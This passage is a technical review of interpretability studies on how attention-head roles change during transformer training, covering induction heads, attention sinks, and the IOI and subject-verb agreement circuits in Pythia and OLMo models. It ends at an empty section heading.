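Role changes are easier to explain in a model small enough to analyze in detail. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer much like those in the group's 2024 clamping study. The task was also similar. Each sequence showed two labeled handwritten characters, then another drawing of one of them, and the model had to give that character's label.

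In the 2024 study, labels were random in every sequence. Here each of the 12,800 characters kept one label throughout training. The model could therefore either read the answer from the sequence or learn which label belongs to which character. Four tests distinguish the possible strategies:

| Test sequence | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|
| The labels are 0 and 1, which the model never saw with these characters | Reading the pairing from the sequence |
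| The correct label is present, but next to a different character | Remembering which of the labels shown fits the character |
| The correct label is absent | Remembering the label with no help |
| The two characters' usual labels are swapped | The answer shows which strategy is stronger |

The model first learned to read the pairing from the sequence, which is in-context learning. This ability later faded and gave way to another strategy, in which the model remembers which label fits a character but can choose only among labels in the sequence ("context-constrained in-weights learning" in the paper, "label recall" here). The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. By the end, accuracy on the label recall test was 98.7%, but the model could hardly name a label that was absent from the sequence.

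Given the sequence X, 24, Y, 25, X, the model uses ordinary induction during the in-context stage. Layer 1 heads at the label 24 attend to the X before it, which lets layer 2 heads at the final X attend to 24 and copy it.

In the later stage, the layer 1 heads at 24 attend to 24 itself instead. Singh and colleagues believe these heads write a kind of typical image of the character that 24 belongs to, though they couldn't verify this directly. The layer 2 heads at the final X then match this image, attend to 24 and copy it as before. They can now do this wherever 24 is in the sequence, even right after Y.

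### Swapping weights between checkpoints

To find out which layer was responsible for the change, Singh and colleagues built hybrid models from different checkpoints of the same training run. In one set, layer 2 and the output weights came from the end of training, while the embeddings and layer 1 came from successive checkpoints. Apart from an initial stretch, in-context learning rose and fell in these hybrids as it had in the original model. The final layer 2 weights could therefore still support in-context learning when combined with the embeddings and layer 1 of an earlier checkpoint, even though the fully trained model no longer learned in context.

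In the other set, they fixed the embeddings and layer 1 at one checkpoint and took the rest of the model from later ones. The model still behaved almost as it had at the fixed checkpoint, so the switch between strategies comes from the first half of the model. Because the embeddings and layer 1 came from the same checkpoint in each swap, the swaps don't show how much of the change is in the layer 1 heads' own weights.

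The layer 2 weights may change during training, but any changes barely affect behavior. On sequences with swapped labels, the layer 2 heads first attended more to the label that followed the matching character and later attended more to the other one. Judged by attention, they lost their induction role and took up the opposite one, but the swapping test indicates that they kept doing the same computation on different inputs.

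### Why the strategies both help and compete

In-context learning fades in this model, so it is puzzling that it appears at all. It appears partly because it shares layer 2 with label recall.

Singh and colleagues trained a new model on sequences with random labels, where only in-context learning works, and it got stuck on a long plateau. When they repeated the training with layer 2 and the output weights fixed at their final values from the ordinary run, the model learned quickly. The pressure to learn label recall had apparently helped build a layer that in-context learning could use.

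Those final weights might have been useful only because the ordinary model had gone through an in-context stage. To test this, the team took layer 2 weights from a model trained only on label recall. These also helped, but only when taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Earlier weights were probably too undeveloped, and later ones too specialized.

The competition takes place in layer 1. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the head can't attend fully to both the previous token and its own position. A model that had completely learned label recall never developed in-context learning after the researchers switched it to the ordinary training sequences.

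Label recall doesn't need the earlier stage, however. It developed on much the same schedule when the researchers prevented layer 1 heads from attending to the previous token. This is a useful comparison for the FV conjecture, because here too one role precedes another in the same circuit, yet the later strategy doesn't depend on the earlier one.

The previous-token role didn't depend on particular heads either. In the main run, heads 1, 4 and 7 of layer 1 had this role. When the researchers retrained the model from the same initial weights with those three switched off, in-context learning appeared only slightly later.

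Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a loss function that extends the product model from their 2024 study. With single numbers in place of their vectors, it is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α a²d²

Here b and c stand for the shared parts in layer 2, a for attention to the previous token, and d for attention to a head's own position. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and label recall needs d, b and c. The last term makes it costly to have a and d together. With μ = α = 0.1 and b = c = 1, the possible end states are:

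| a | d | Strategy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | In-context learning | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | Both | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | Label recall | 0 |

In the paper's simulations, d is a vector of 160 numbers and the others have 20 each, so d is slower to learn. The model reaches in-context learning first. From there, increasing d lowers the loss, and once d is large, decreasing a lowers it further. In-context learning therefore fades without any change in the data.

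If μ is zero, in-context learning is as good as label recall, and the strategy that forms first should persist. To test this, the researchers made in-context learning easier by using the same drawing for the final character and its earlier copy. In-context learning then persisted in both the small model and a 12-layer one. This is good support for the account because the researchers derived the prediction from the formula before running the experiment.

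In-context learning never appeared with fewer characters and fewer drawings of each, and in two-layer models it required a particular way of encoding positions. Kapl and colleagues also saw in-context learning rise and then decline in 12-layer models on a similar task, but the weight swaps cover only the two-layer model. It is not known whether heads in large language models also change roles by getting new inputs in this way.

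### When only the test result changes

Sometimes a head keeps performing the same function in a way that the usual test misses. Şahin and colleagues trained models with a penalty on the prefix-matching pattern. The prefix-matching scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences by attending one position away from the usual target, where the information was also available. The scores alone would have wrongly indicated that these heads were not doing induction.

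A head could also go from copying to suppression without any change in its prefix-matching score, so relying on the score could miss this change of role. In the model trained with little incentive to copy, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

The choice of task matters as well. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave fully trained Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labeled A or B by a hidden rule, then asked for the label of a fifth pair. Among heads sensitive to the example labels, one group supported the correct answer and another opposed it. In Pythia 410M, removing the supporting group lowered the correct label's lead over the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing group raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost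 no effect.

Wang then tested the same heads on other tasks. One group opposed correct answers on a rule task and when naming capitals, but supported them when giving antonyms. No weights changed between these tests. A head like this could have an FV score close to zero when averaged over many tasks, even though it clearly affects each one.

Ablation can also make two different roles look like one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares FV heads with concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. Ablating either type reduces translation accuracy. But patching FV heads from one translation prompt into another changed the language of the answer, while patching concept induction heads changed its meaning.

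### Changing roles in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for role changes across all 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B. They used the final model and 40 earlier snapshots, one every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000. Their prompts covered 160 facts, such as Canada's capital, across ten relations, with one sentence template per relation.

For every token in these sentences, they traced the strongest contributions backward from the model's output. A head belongs to the circuit for that token if its contribution exceeds a cutoff. They then averaged each head's membership over different sets of tokens and gave it a role if the average exceeded 0.1. A head that qualified for several roles got the broadest one:

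| Role | Averaged over | First snapshot | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens of all facts | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | Subjects and answers of all facts | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers in one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | The answer to one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Deactivated | None of the above | 911 | 601 |

The number of active heads rose from 113 (11% of the total) to 423 (41%). General heads were the most stable, and heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in earlier or later layers. Much of this change happened after the model had learned the facts. The model gave the right first token for 80% of the location facts by step 25,000 and for 80% of the facts about people by step 70,000.

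"Deactivated" is a misleading name, because it only means that a head contributed little on these short factual sentences. An induction head, for instance, would have had few repetitions to use. The number of active heads could also have risen because contributions became more evenly spread, putting more heads above the cutoff, rather than because hundreds of heads began contributing.

For answer-specific heads, the overlap between the last snapshot and the final model was only 0.2, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If each list had 99 heads, they would share 33. The last snapshot was taken after 838 billion tokens and the final model had trained on 2,731 billion, so more than two-thirds of training lies between them, although the paper describes the snapshot as "just before the final model". The low overlap therefore doesn't show that heads were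 changing roles rapidly at the end.

The 0.1 threshold could also produce much of this turnover. The average for a single fact covers only the tokens of its answer. If the answer has fewer than ten tokens, a head passes the threshold by entering the circuit for just one token. One fact out of 160 is then enough to classify the head as answer-specific.

A head can become a relation-answer head almost as easily. Each relation has 12 to 20 facts, and if the answers are one token long, two facts are enough in nine of the ten relations. Two facts could therefore move a head from deactivated to answer-specific to relation-answer. They affect the general role much less, because its average covers all 160 facts. Some of the difference in stability between the roles therefore comes from how they are defined.

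A rough calculation shows how much small fluctuations could matter. In the final model, 700 heads had none of the three broader roles. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering the circuit for any given fact, about 100 of them would count as answer-specific, close to the actual 99. Two lists drawn at random this way would have an overlap of about 0.08. The observed overlap of 0.2 is higher, so the lists aren't pure noise, but heads close to the cutoff could account for many of the changes. Hakimi and colleagues also found that heads often moved in both directions between the deactivated and answer-specific roles, as one would expect of heads near the cutoff.

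Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold may bias the results, but report that the general trends hold under reasonable changes to it. That supports the growth in active heads more than it supports the overlap of 0.2. In *From Copying to Composition*, changing only the questions lowered the overlap to 0.25–0.67, though the test and models were different. Classifying the heads of a single OLMo snapshot twice, with two separate sets of facts, would show how much overlap to expect when no head has changed.

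## Induction heads are replaced while attention sinks accumulate

Turnover means that a role passes from some heads to others while the model's behavior persists. Researchers usually measure it by the Jaccard overlap between two lists of heads, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose heads A, B, C, D and E do induction at an early checkpoint, and A, B and F do it at the end. The overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Recall, the share of final heads that were already on the early list, is 2/3, or 67%. Recall is higher because the heads that dropped out (C, D and E) lower the overlap but don't affect recall.

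Xu found that induction heads were replaced while attention sinks accumulated in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. About two-thirds of the final induction heads were detectable within the first 0.3–2% of training, but the first and final lists overlapped by only 0.29–0.33. Meanwhile, attention sinks grew from almost none to more than half of all heads.

### What counts as an induction head or a sink

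Xu tests heads on sequences of 256 random tokens in which a token A appears once, followed by a token B, and then appears again at the end. Xu measures how strongly each head attends from the final A to a target token, as a ratio to a baseline for other positions. The target is B for induction heads, the earlier A for duplicate-token heads, and the first token for sinks. The cutoff for induction heads is a ratio of 50. A head counts toward the share of sinks if its highest ratio is for the first token and is at least 30.

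A head can count as a sink in this study while most of its attention goes elsewhere, because the cutoff ratios of 50 and 30 correspond to about 16% and 11% of its attention. These percentages assume that the baseline is the head's own average attention to other positions. The paper's printed formula uses a fixed baseline instead, but that would cap the ratio at about 255, and Xu reports much higher values.

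The paper describes ten checkpoints per model but lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. It covers one training run of each model.

### Which heads left and which joined

Xu gives the overlaps without the full lists, but the other reported figures are enough to work out the counts:

| Model | First list | Final list | On both | On either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
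| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |

In Pythia, L4H4 (head 4 of layer 4, counting from zero) was the strongest induction head both at 6 billion tokens and at the end of training. L5H7 was nearly as strong at 6 billion tokens, with a ratio of 164, but fell to around the cutoff by the end. L7H0 was not on the list at 6 billion tokens but ended with a ratio of 113.

The changes in OLMoE were larger. Its two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern. L7H15's ratio fell from 165 to 3, and L6H1's fell from 156 to 1, which means L6H1 attended to B no more than to any other token. L9H8's ratio rose from 25 to 165.

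OLMo has the same overlap as Pythia for a different reason. Its one early head stayed and two more joined, including L12H8, which rose from 1 to 56. Xu concludes that OLMo gained heads without losing any. That is true of the first and final lists, but Xu also reports at least three heads above the cutoff at 23 billion tokens, and the last of the three final heads did not pass the cutoff until the end of training. At least one other head must therefore have risen above the cutoff and fallen back below it in between.

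The lists are so short that one head near the cutoff can change the overlap a lot. If L5H7 had finished just above 50, Pythia's overlap would have been 0.50. Xu tried cutoffs from 30 to 100 and got overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5, so the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. The recall figure is rougher for OLMoE because two-thirds of four heads is not a whole number. Xu seems to count two of the four as reaching the milestone.

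The test can give a stable list of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training data changed from one collection of web text to another. The same five induction heads passed before and after 8,000 further steps, an overlap of 1.00. This was a short stretch late in training, but the result makes it less likely that measurement noise alone caused the large changes in Pythia and OLMoE.

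### Removing the heads that lost the pattern

A head that loses the induction pattern can still matter for induction, so Xu also ablated heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the test sequences, in percentage points. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Heads removed | When the first list formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three that dropped out, all now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
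| Pythia: final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: those that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L6H1, now a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10H2, now a sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: late recruits | −1.7 | −4.3 |

Xu concludes that heads stop contributing to induction if they later become attention sinks, but continue contributing if they become duplicate-token heads.

The Pythia result is good evidence for the first half of this claim, since the same three heads went from very important to dispensable. L10H2 adds little because its induction ratio started at only 59, and without an early ablation there is no evidence that it ever mattered much. Only OLMoE supports the second half, because no head in the other two models went from induction to duplicate-token attention.

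The ablations also imply that the ability itself declined by more than half on this test, although Xu describes it as stable while the heads change. The paper doesn't discuss this decline. An ablation can't lower accuracy by more than its starting value, so Pythia must have scored at least 10.2% when the first list formed, but it scored 4.05% at the end of training. OLMoE likewise went from at least 10.3% to 4.80%.

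The low scores probably reflect the test more than the models. Only one token repeats among 256 random ones, so the sequence contains little evidence that copying will help. The Pythia-style model that Şahin and colleagues trained did far better on fully repeated sequences. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also reports that removing one random set of heads from Pythia's induction layers *raised* accuracy to 36%, while removing eight other random sets gave 0.65% to 28%. Something in those layers seems to suppress copying, though the paper could not identify it. Because the controls vary so much, a change of a few points is hard to interpret, so Xu compared each late ablation with four to eight random ones. Ablating L6H1 had a clearly different effect from its controls, but ablating the three former induction heads in Pythia did not.

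### Is a duplicate-token head part of the induction circuit?

Xu argues that L6H1 moved to a new position within the induction circuit instead of leaving it, because finding the earlier A is a step in induction. The paper cites Olsson and colleagues for this, but their standard mechanism relies on a previous-token head and doesn't require any head to attend to the earlier A.

Duplicate-token heads are part of the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, in which a head copies the *position* of the earlier A to the final A. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both mechanisms.

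The alternative requires position information that heads can move through the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues ruled it out for their own models because those models don't add positions to the stream. OLMoE doesn't either, because it follows the Llama design and uses rotary embeddings, which encode position only by rotating queries and keys inside each head. According to *Induction heads—illustrated*, a model could in theory work out positions again and then move them, but there was no known evidence of this.

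Other ablations support the standard mechanism. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing eight previous-token heads from OLMoE cut accuracy to 0.30%, compared with 1.30% when random heads were removed. Removing the previous-token heads from Pythia or OLMo cut accuracy to zero. Xu (2026) also found in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* that previous-token heads were the most important group in OLMoE on three of four more complex tasks.

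A duplicate-token head also cannot supply the answer directly. It attends to the earlier A, which comes before B, and because each position can only receive information from itself and earlier positions, nothing stored there can depend on B. The head must therefore affect the prediction through other components. It might improve the induction heads' queries, or carry a general signal that the text is repeating, which would make later layers rely more on copying. One could test this by removing L6H1 and checking whether the induction heads still attend to B.

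The ablation result is better supported than the explanation. L3H15 in OLMoE was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never had an induction ratio above 1. Removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer. Screening only for attention to B therefore misses heads that matter for induction, at least in this model.

### Sinks only accumulate

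The number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Xu reports that no head stopped being a sink in any model, whatever the cutoff. By contrast, of the 37 heads in OLMoE that initially attended mainly to their own position, 22 stopped doing so and 29 others started, a Jaccard overlap of 0.23.

In OLMo and OLMoE, most sinks appeared long after the induction heads:

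| First checkpoint with | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Sinks as 10% of heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Sinks as 50% of heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| *Final share of sinks* | *58%* | *81%* | *76%* |

The claim that sinks never revert has one apparent exception. The paper reports that OLMo's first sink appeared in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but its tables show no sinks at 23 or 52 billion. Either a head stopped being a sink or one of these figures is wrong.

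In OLMo, sinks rose from 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with the gradual rise in OLMoE. But the two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the rise could have been fairly steady over that period. Xu describes them as adjacent published checkpoints, although the developers announced a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. Testing a few of those in between would show how sudden the rise was.

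Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design because, Xu says, both models trained on a dataset called DCLM. Xu is mistaken about OLMo's training data, which AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists as Dolma 1.7, a different dataset. The difference between the models could therefore come from the data or the design.

Sinks don't always appear long after induction heads, either. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them.

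### Why the first two layers have none

Xu found no sinks in layers 0 and 1 of any model at any checkpoint. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and spread outward. In OLMoE, layer 2 had none until about 2.5 trillion tokens into training, and in Pythia the first four layers never had any. Xu calls the absence from the first two layers an architectural property rather than something the models learned.

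Measurements by Gu and colleagues suggest a more specific reason, which is that heads in the earliest layers have no signal that marks the first token. With rotary embeddings, an ordinary word at the start of a text enters layer 0 with the same vector as that word anywhere else. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector becomes far larger than the others after about two layers. Its keys then point in a direction that most queries match, so it attracts attention.

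Gu and colleagues found support for this when they fed Llama and Mistral models a single token repeated many times and the sinks disappeared. With this input, every position has the same vector as the first, so no position stands out.

Not all transformers have this restriction, however. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) produced a sink in a one-layer model. Each of their sequences began with the same special token, which a head can recognize immediately.

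### Why sinks form and persist

A softmax head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. Guo and colleagues studied this with an artificial task on sequences of characters. The next character usually depended only on the current one, a pattern the model's MLP could learn. After any of three "trigger" characters, however, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The model's single attention head learned to copy at triggers and to attend to the first token everywhere else.

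In this model, attention to the first token and the shrinking of its value vector reinforce each other. If the value vector is small, attending to the token does little harm, so attention moves there. The more attention the token gets, the more its value vector disturbs the predictions, so training shrinks that vector further. Guo and colleagues proved that if the value vector is small and uniform, the first token's attention score grows as ½ ln t, where t is training time. The ratio of its attention weight to another token's therefore grows as √t, so doubling the ratio takes four times as much training. The process ends in a state where the gradient is zero, which may be why heads that become sinks tend to remain sinks. The team also saw the value vector shrink during the training of OLMo-7B, but the evidence there for logarithmic growth was inconclusive.

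Researchers have tested what causes sinks by changing the attention formula. Sinks did not form in the artificial task when Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that lets all weights be zero. Gu and colleagues also found no sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, in which the weights need not add up to one.

Sinks may also help the model as a whole. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention blends the tokens' vectors until they become indistinguishable. Models trained without a special start token still form sinks at the first position, though slightly weaker ones.

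### Idle heads and dormant heads

A head that attends to the first token isn't necessarily idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes heads that use a sink to avoid changing anything from heads that use it to broadcast shared information to many positions. Their attention patterns look the same, so telling them apart requires examining the value vectors and the head's output. Xu's counts use only attention, so they can't separate the two kinds.

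Many heads are sinks on some inputs and active on others. Guo and colleagues call these active-dormant heads and give the example of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, which is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

Induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models look like pure sinks on generic text, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), but on the second copy of a repeated random sequence, 84–93% of their attention goes to the induction target. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes induction heads in small models that act as sinks at positions where the context gives no basis for a prediction. In Pythia 410M, head L11H14 has both patterns at once, with a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, and removing it alone halves induction accuracy.

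Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how many heads a model can do without on a given input. They tested 14 models on multiple-choice exam questions, choosing which heads to set to zero separately for each question. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within one percentage point. The size of a head's output best identified inactive heads, and relying on first-token attention missed more than 7% of heads. The models and definitions differ from Xu's, but 12% is so far below Xu's 58–81% that most sinks are probably not idle.

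This leaves some doubt about the three Pythia heads that stopped mattering for induction. Xu's test repeats the token A, which should activate a dormant induction head, but some induction heads match stretches of text longer than one token. Ablating the three heads on fully repeated passages, and on code, would show whether they have lost the role or are only dormant on Xu's test.

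## Task circuits whose heads change while behavior holds

A model can keep doing a task well while the heads that perform it change. Xu found this turnover in induction heads, and other researchers have found it in the circuits for two well-studied tasks.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the two-name task that Dahiya and Blondin used to study suppression. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". In subject-verb agreement, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers agree that the heads behind these abilities change, but some describe the change as new heads carrying out the same algorithm and others as a reorganization of the mechanism itself.

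### How heads choose the right name

In the fully trained Pythia 160M, Tigges and colleagues found an IOI circuit with three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads help.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) pass on which name was repeated and where it stood.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and copy it. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name and don't rely on the S-inhibition heads.

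Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides IOI and agreement, they studied a pronoun task and a task with years, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period, though their speed and strength varied between models. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the time the models learned the year task. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the model with 160 million.

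### Replacements in Pythia 160M

Some of these heads later lost their roles, but performance on the tasks stayed high. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 started to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its role toward the end of training, as L11H0 became a stronger successor head.

The test for name movers passes the model's early vector for a name through the head's OV matrix and checks whether the same name is among the five tokens with the highest logits. The successor test is similar. Both tests bypass nearly everything between the first layer and the head, so a change in a score means that the head's weights changed or that the model's early vectors for names or numbers did.

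Neither test measures where a head attends. L4H6 could copy names, but this doesn't show that it chose between two names as the final name movers do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the final name movers as L8H2, L8H10, L9H4 and L10H7, all at least four layers after L4H6. The handover from L5H9 to L11H0 is a closer match, but the evidence is a single training run in which one head's score fell as the other's rose. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components compensate for a lost one, may keep performance steady, but they did not test this.

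### Testing whether the algorithm persists

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step the known types of heads accounted for. They used path patching with outputs from an altered prompt, and measured each effect as the change in the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They computed three ratios:

| Step | Effect of these heads | Divided by the effect of |
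|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads, directly on the logits | All heads on the logits |
| Choosing the name | S-inhibition heads on the name movers | All heads on the name movers |
| Detecting the repetition | Induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads | All heads on the S-inhibition heads |

For example, if the absolute values of all heads' direct effects add up to 5.0, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads account for 3.8 of that, the first ratio is 76%.

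The researchers classified the heads again at each checkpoint, so a ratio can stay the same while its heads change, but it falls if heads of an unknown type take over a step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and the ratio for giving the answer was above 70%. This is good evidence that the same kinds of heads continued to perform most of the task.

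The test for whether a head detects the repetition is the loosest. It requires only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, although the researchers also inspected attention patterns by hand. The measurements begin only once every type of head is present, so they leave out the earlier period when, as Dahiya and Blondin found, copying heads pushed the model toward the wrong name.

Tigges and colleagues ran this test only on IOI. Their broader conclusion that algorithms often remain stable is therefore an extrapolation, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more kinds of solutions. They compared the circuit's components across checkpoints for all four tasks. Components entered and left throughout training, but the circuits gradually became more like the final ones. Membership was steadier in larger models, and the pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably late in training.

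### Agreement moves to another head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M. A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right because the models always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia 1B got 99.0% right and the median 410M run got 96.9%. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

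To find the heads responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap G, which is the average of ln(probability of the right verb / probability of the wrong verb). They then computed two scores for each head:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_average is the gap after replacing the head's output with its average. G_swapped is the gap after replacing the head's output with its output on the matching sentence, whose subject has the opposite number. G_other is the model's gap on that matching sentence. It is negative because the original verb still counts as the right one.

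For L13H7 in the fully trained Pythia 1B, G is 3.48 and G_average is 1.15, so the necessity is 2.33/3.48, or 67%. G_swapped is −1.25 and G_other is −3.48, so the sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68%. This sufficiency means that changing the head's output has about two-thirds of the effect of changing the subject itself, not that the head can do the task alone.

L13H7 had almost no role when the model first learned agreement. This table gives the lower of the two scores for the three main heads:

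| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The role passed gradually from L15H7 to L13H7 over tens of thousands of steps, and both heads contributed during the transition. In the smaller model, by contrast, L4H6 lost its role suddenly.

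None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. However, a head can rank third with very little influence. In the final Pythia 1B, the third head scored only 6%. The leading head is more informative, and it changed in Pythia 1B and in six of the ten 410M runs. Two of those six are the runs that van der Wal and colleagues had identified as outliers after sudden spikes in loss. The leading head changed in four of the eight ordinary runs. In one of the four where it stayed the same, its score rose from 80% to 88%.

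Ji and colleagues saw a similar handover on a version of their bracket-closing task in Pythia 1B. L7H4 contributed early, L7H5 was prominent at step 3,000, and L7H2 still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either L7H4 or L7H5 increased the model's preference for the right answer. Measuring only the size of each head's effect would miss this change from helping to hurting.

### Neurons that stay and change their route

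Yao and colleagues also examined neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. They ranked the neurons active at the subject by estimated effect on agreement, then counted how many of the top ones they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. In Pythia 1B, this number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 31 by the end. Most of the 410M runs also came to need far fewer neurons, though after step 18,000 the number roughly doubled in one ordinary run and rose by two-thirds in another.

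The important neurons persisted much more than the heads did. All 21 neurons that were important at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still among the final 31, while the leading head changed over this period.

The researchers swapped a neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the swap while blocking the change from passing through one head. The part of the effect that disappeared must have traveled through that head. Early in training, the important neurons affected the verb mostly through L15H7. Later their effect passed through both heads, and by the end it passed mainly through L13H7. The researchers analyzed the top 32 neurons at each checkpoint rather than following a fixed set, but the routing results and the large overlaps between these sets together indicate that many of the same neurons changed their route.

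The two outlier runs were very different. In one, the leading head changed, and none of the 12 neurons that were important at step 50,000 were among the 30 important ones at the end. The model still kept the behavior, and the spike in loss had not harmed agreement.

Neurons may be less stable in other settings. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that the neurons behind a behavior kept changing after the behavior had settled. It notes that Yao and colleagues followed a few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on one task, whereas its own set contains 7,373. It also cites a study of 906 facts in OLMo-7B, in which the top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart.

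### Equally accurate models with one, two or five heads

Researchers can't match heads across seeds by number, because head 7 in one run has no special connection to head 7 in another. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) therefore compares attention patterns. Another approach is to count the heads each run needs.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for ten runs of Pythia 160M in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, a study of how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts for each of four tasks. In IOI, one prompt repeats "John" and the other repeats "Mary", so the right answers differ. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those the same heads had produced at the end of the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.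 A set is "sufficient" if the swap succeeds on more than 90% of pairs.

At the end of training, the ten runs compared as follows on IOI:

| Heads in the smallest sufficient set found | Runs | Accuracy | Success rate of the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| 2 | 4 | 96–99% | 61–89% |
| 3 | 3 | 91–99% | 24–75% |
| 5 | 1 | 97% | 29% |

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many heads carry the answer. The researchers tested each head individually but found most of the larger sets by search, so a sufficient set smaller than the five-head one could exist, though they ruled out any sufficient pair in that run. The smallest sets had two to four heads for agreement and pronouns, and at least 12 for induction.

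*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found even less agreement between seeds in small models. It compared circuits using a numerical fingerprint, and no two of 32 runs on the same task ended with matching fingerprints. The circuits kept changing after the models had learned the task, and 90% of this later change was complete within a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps.

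### How a threshold makes the count jump

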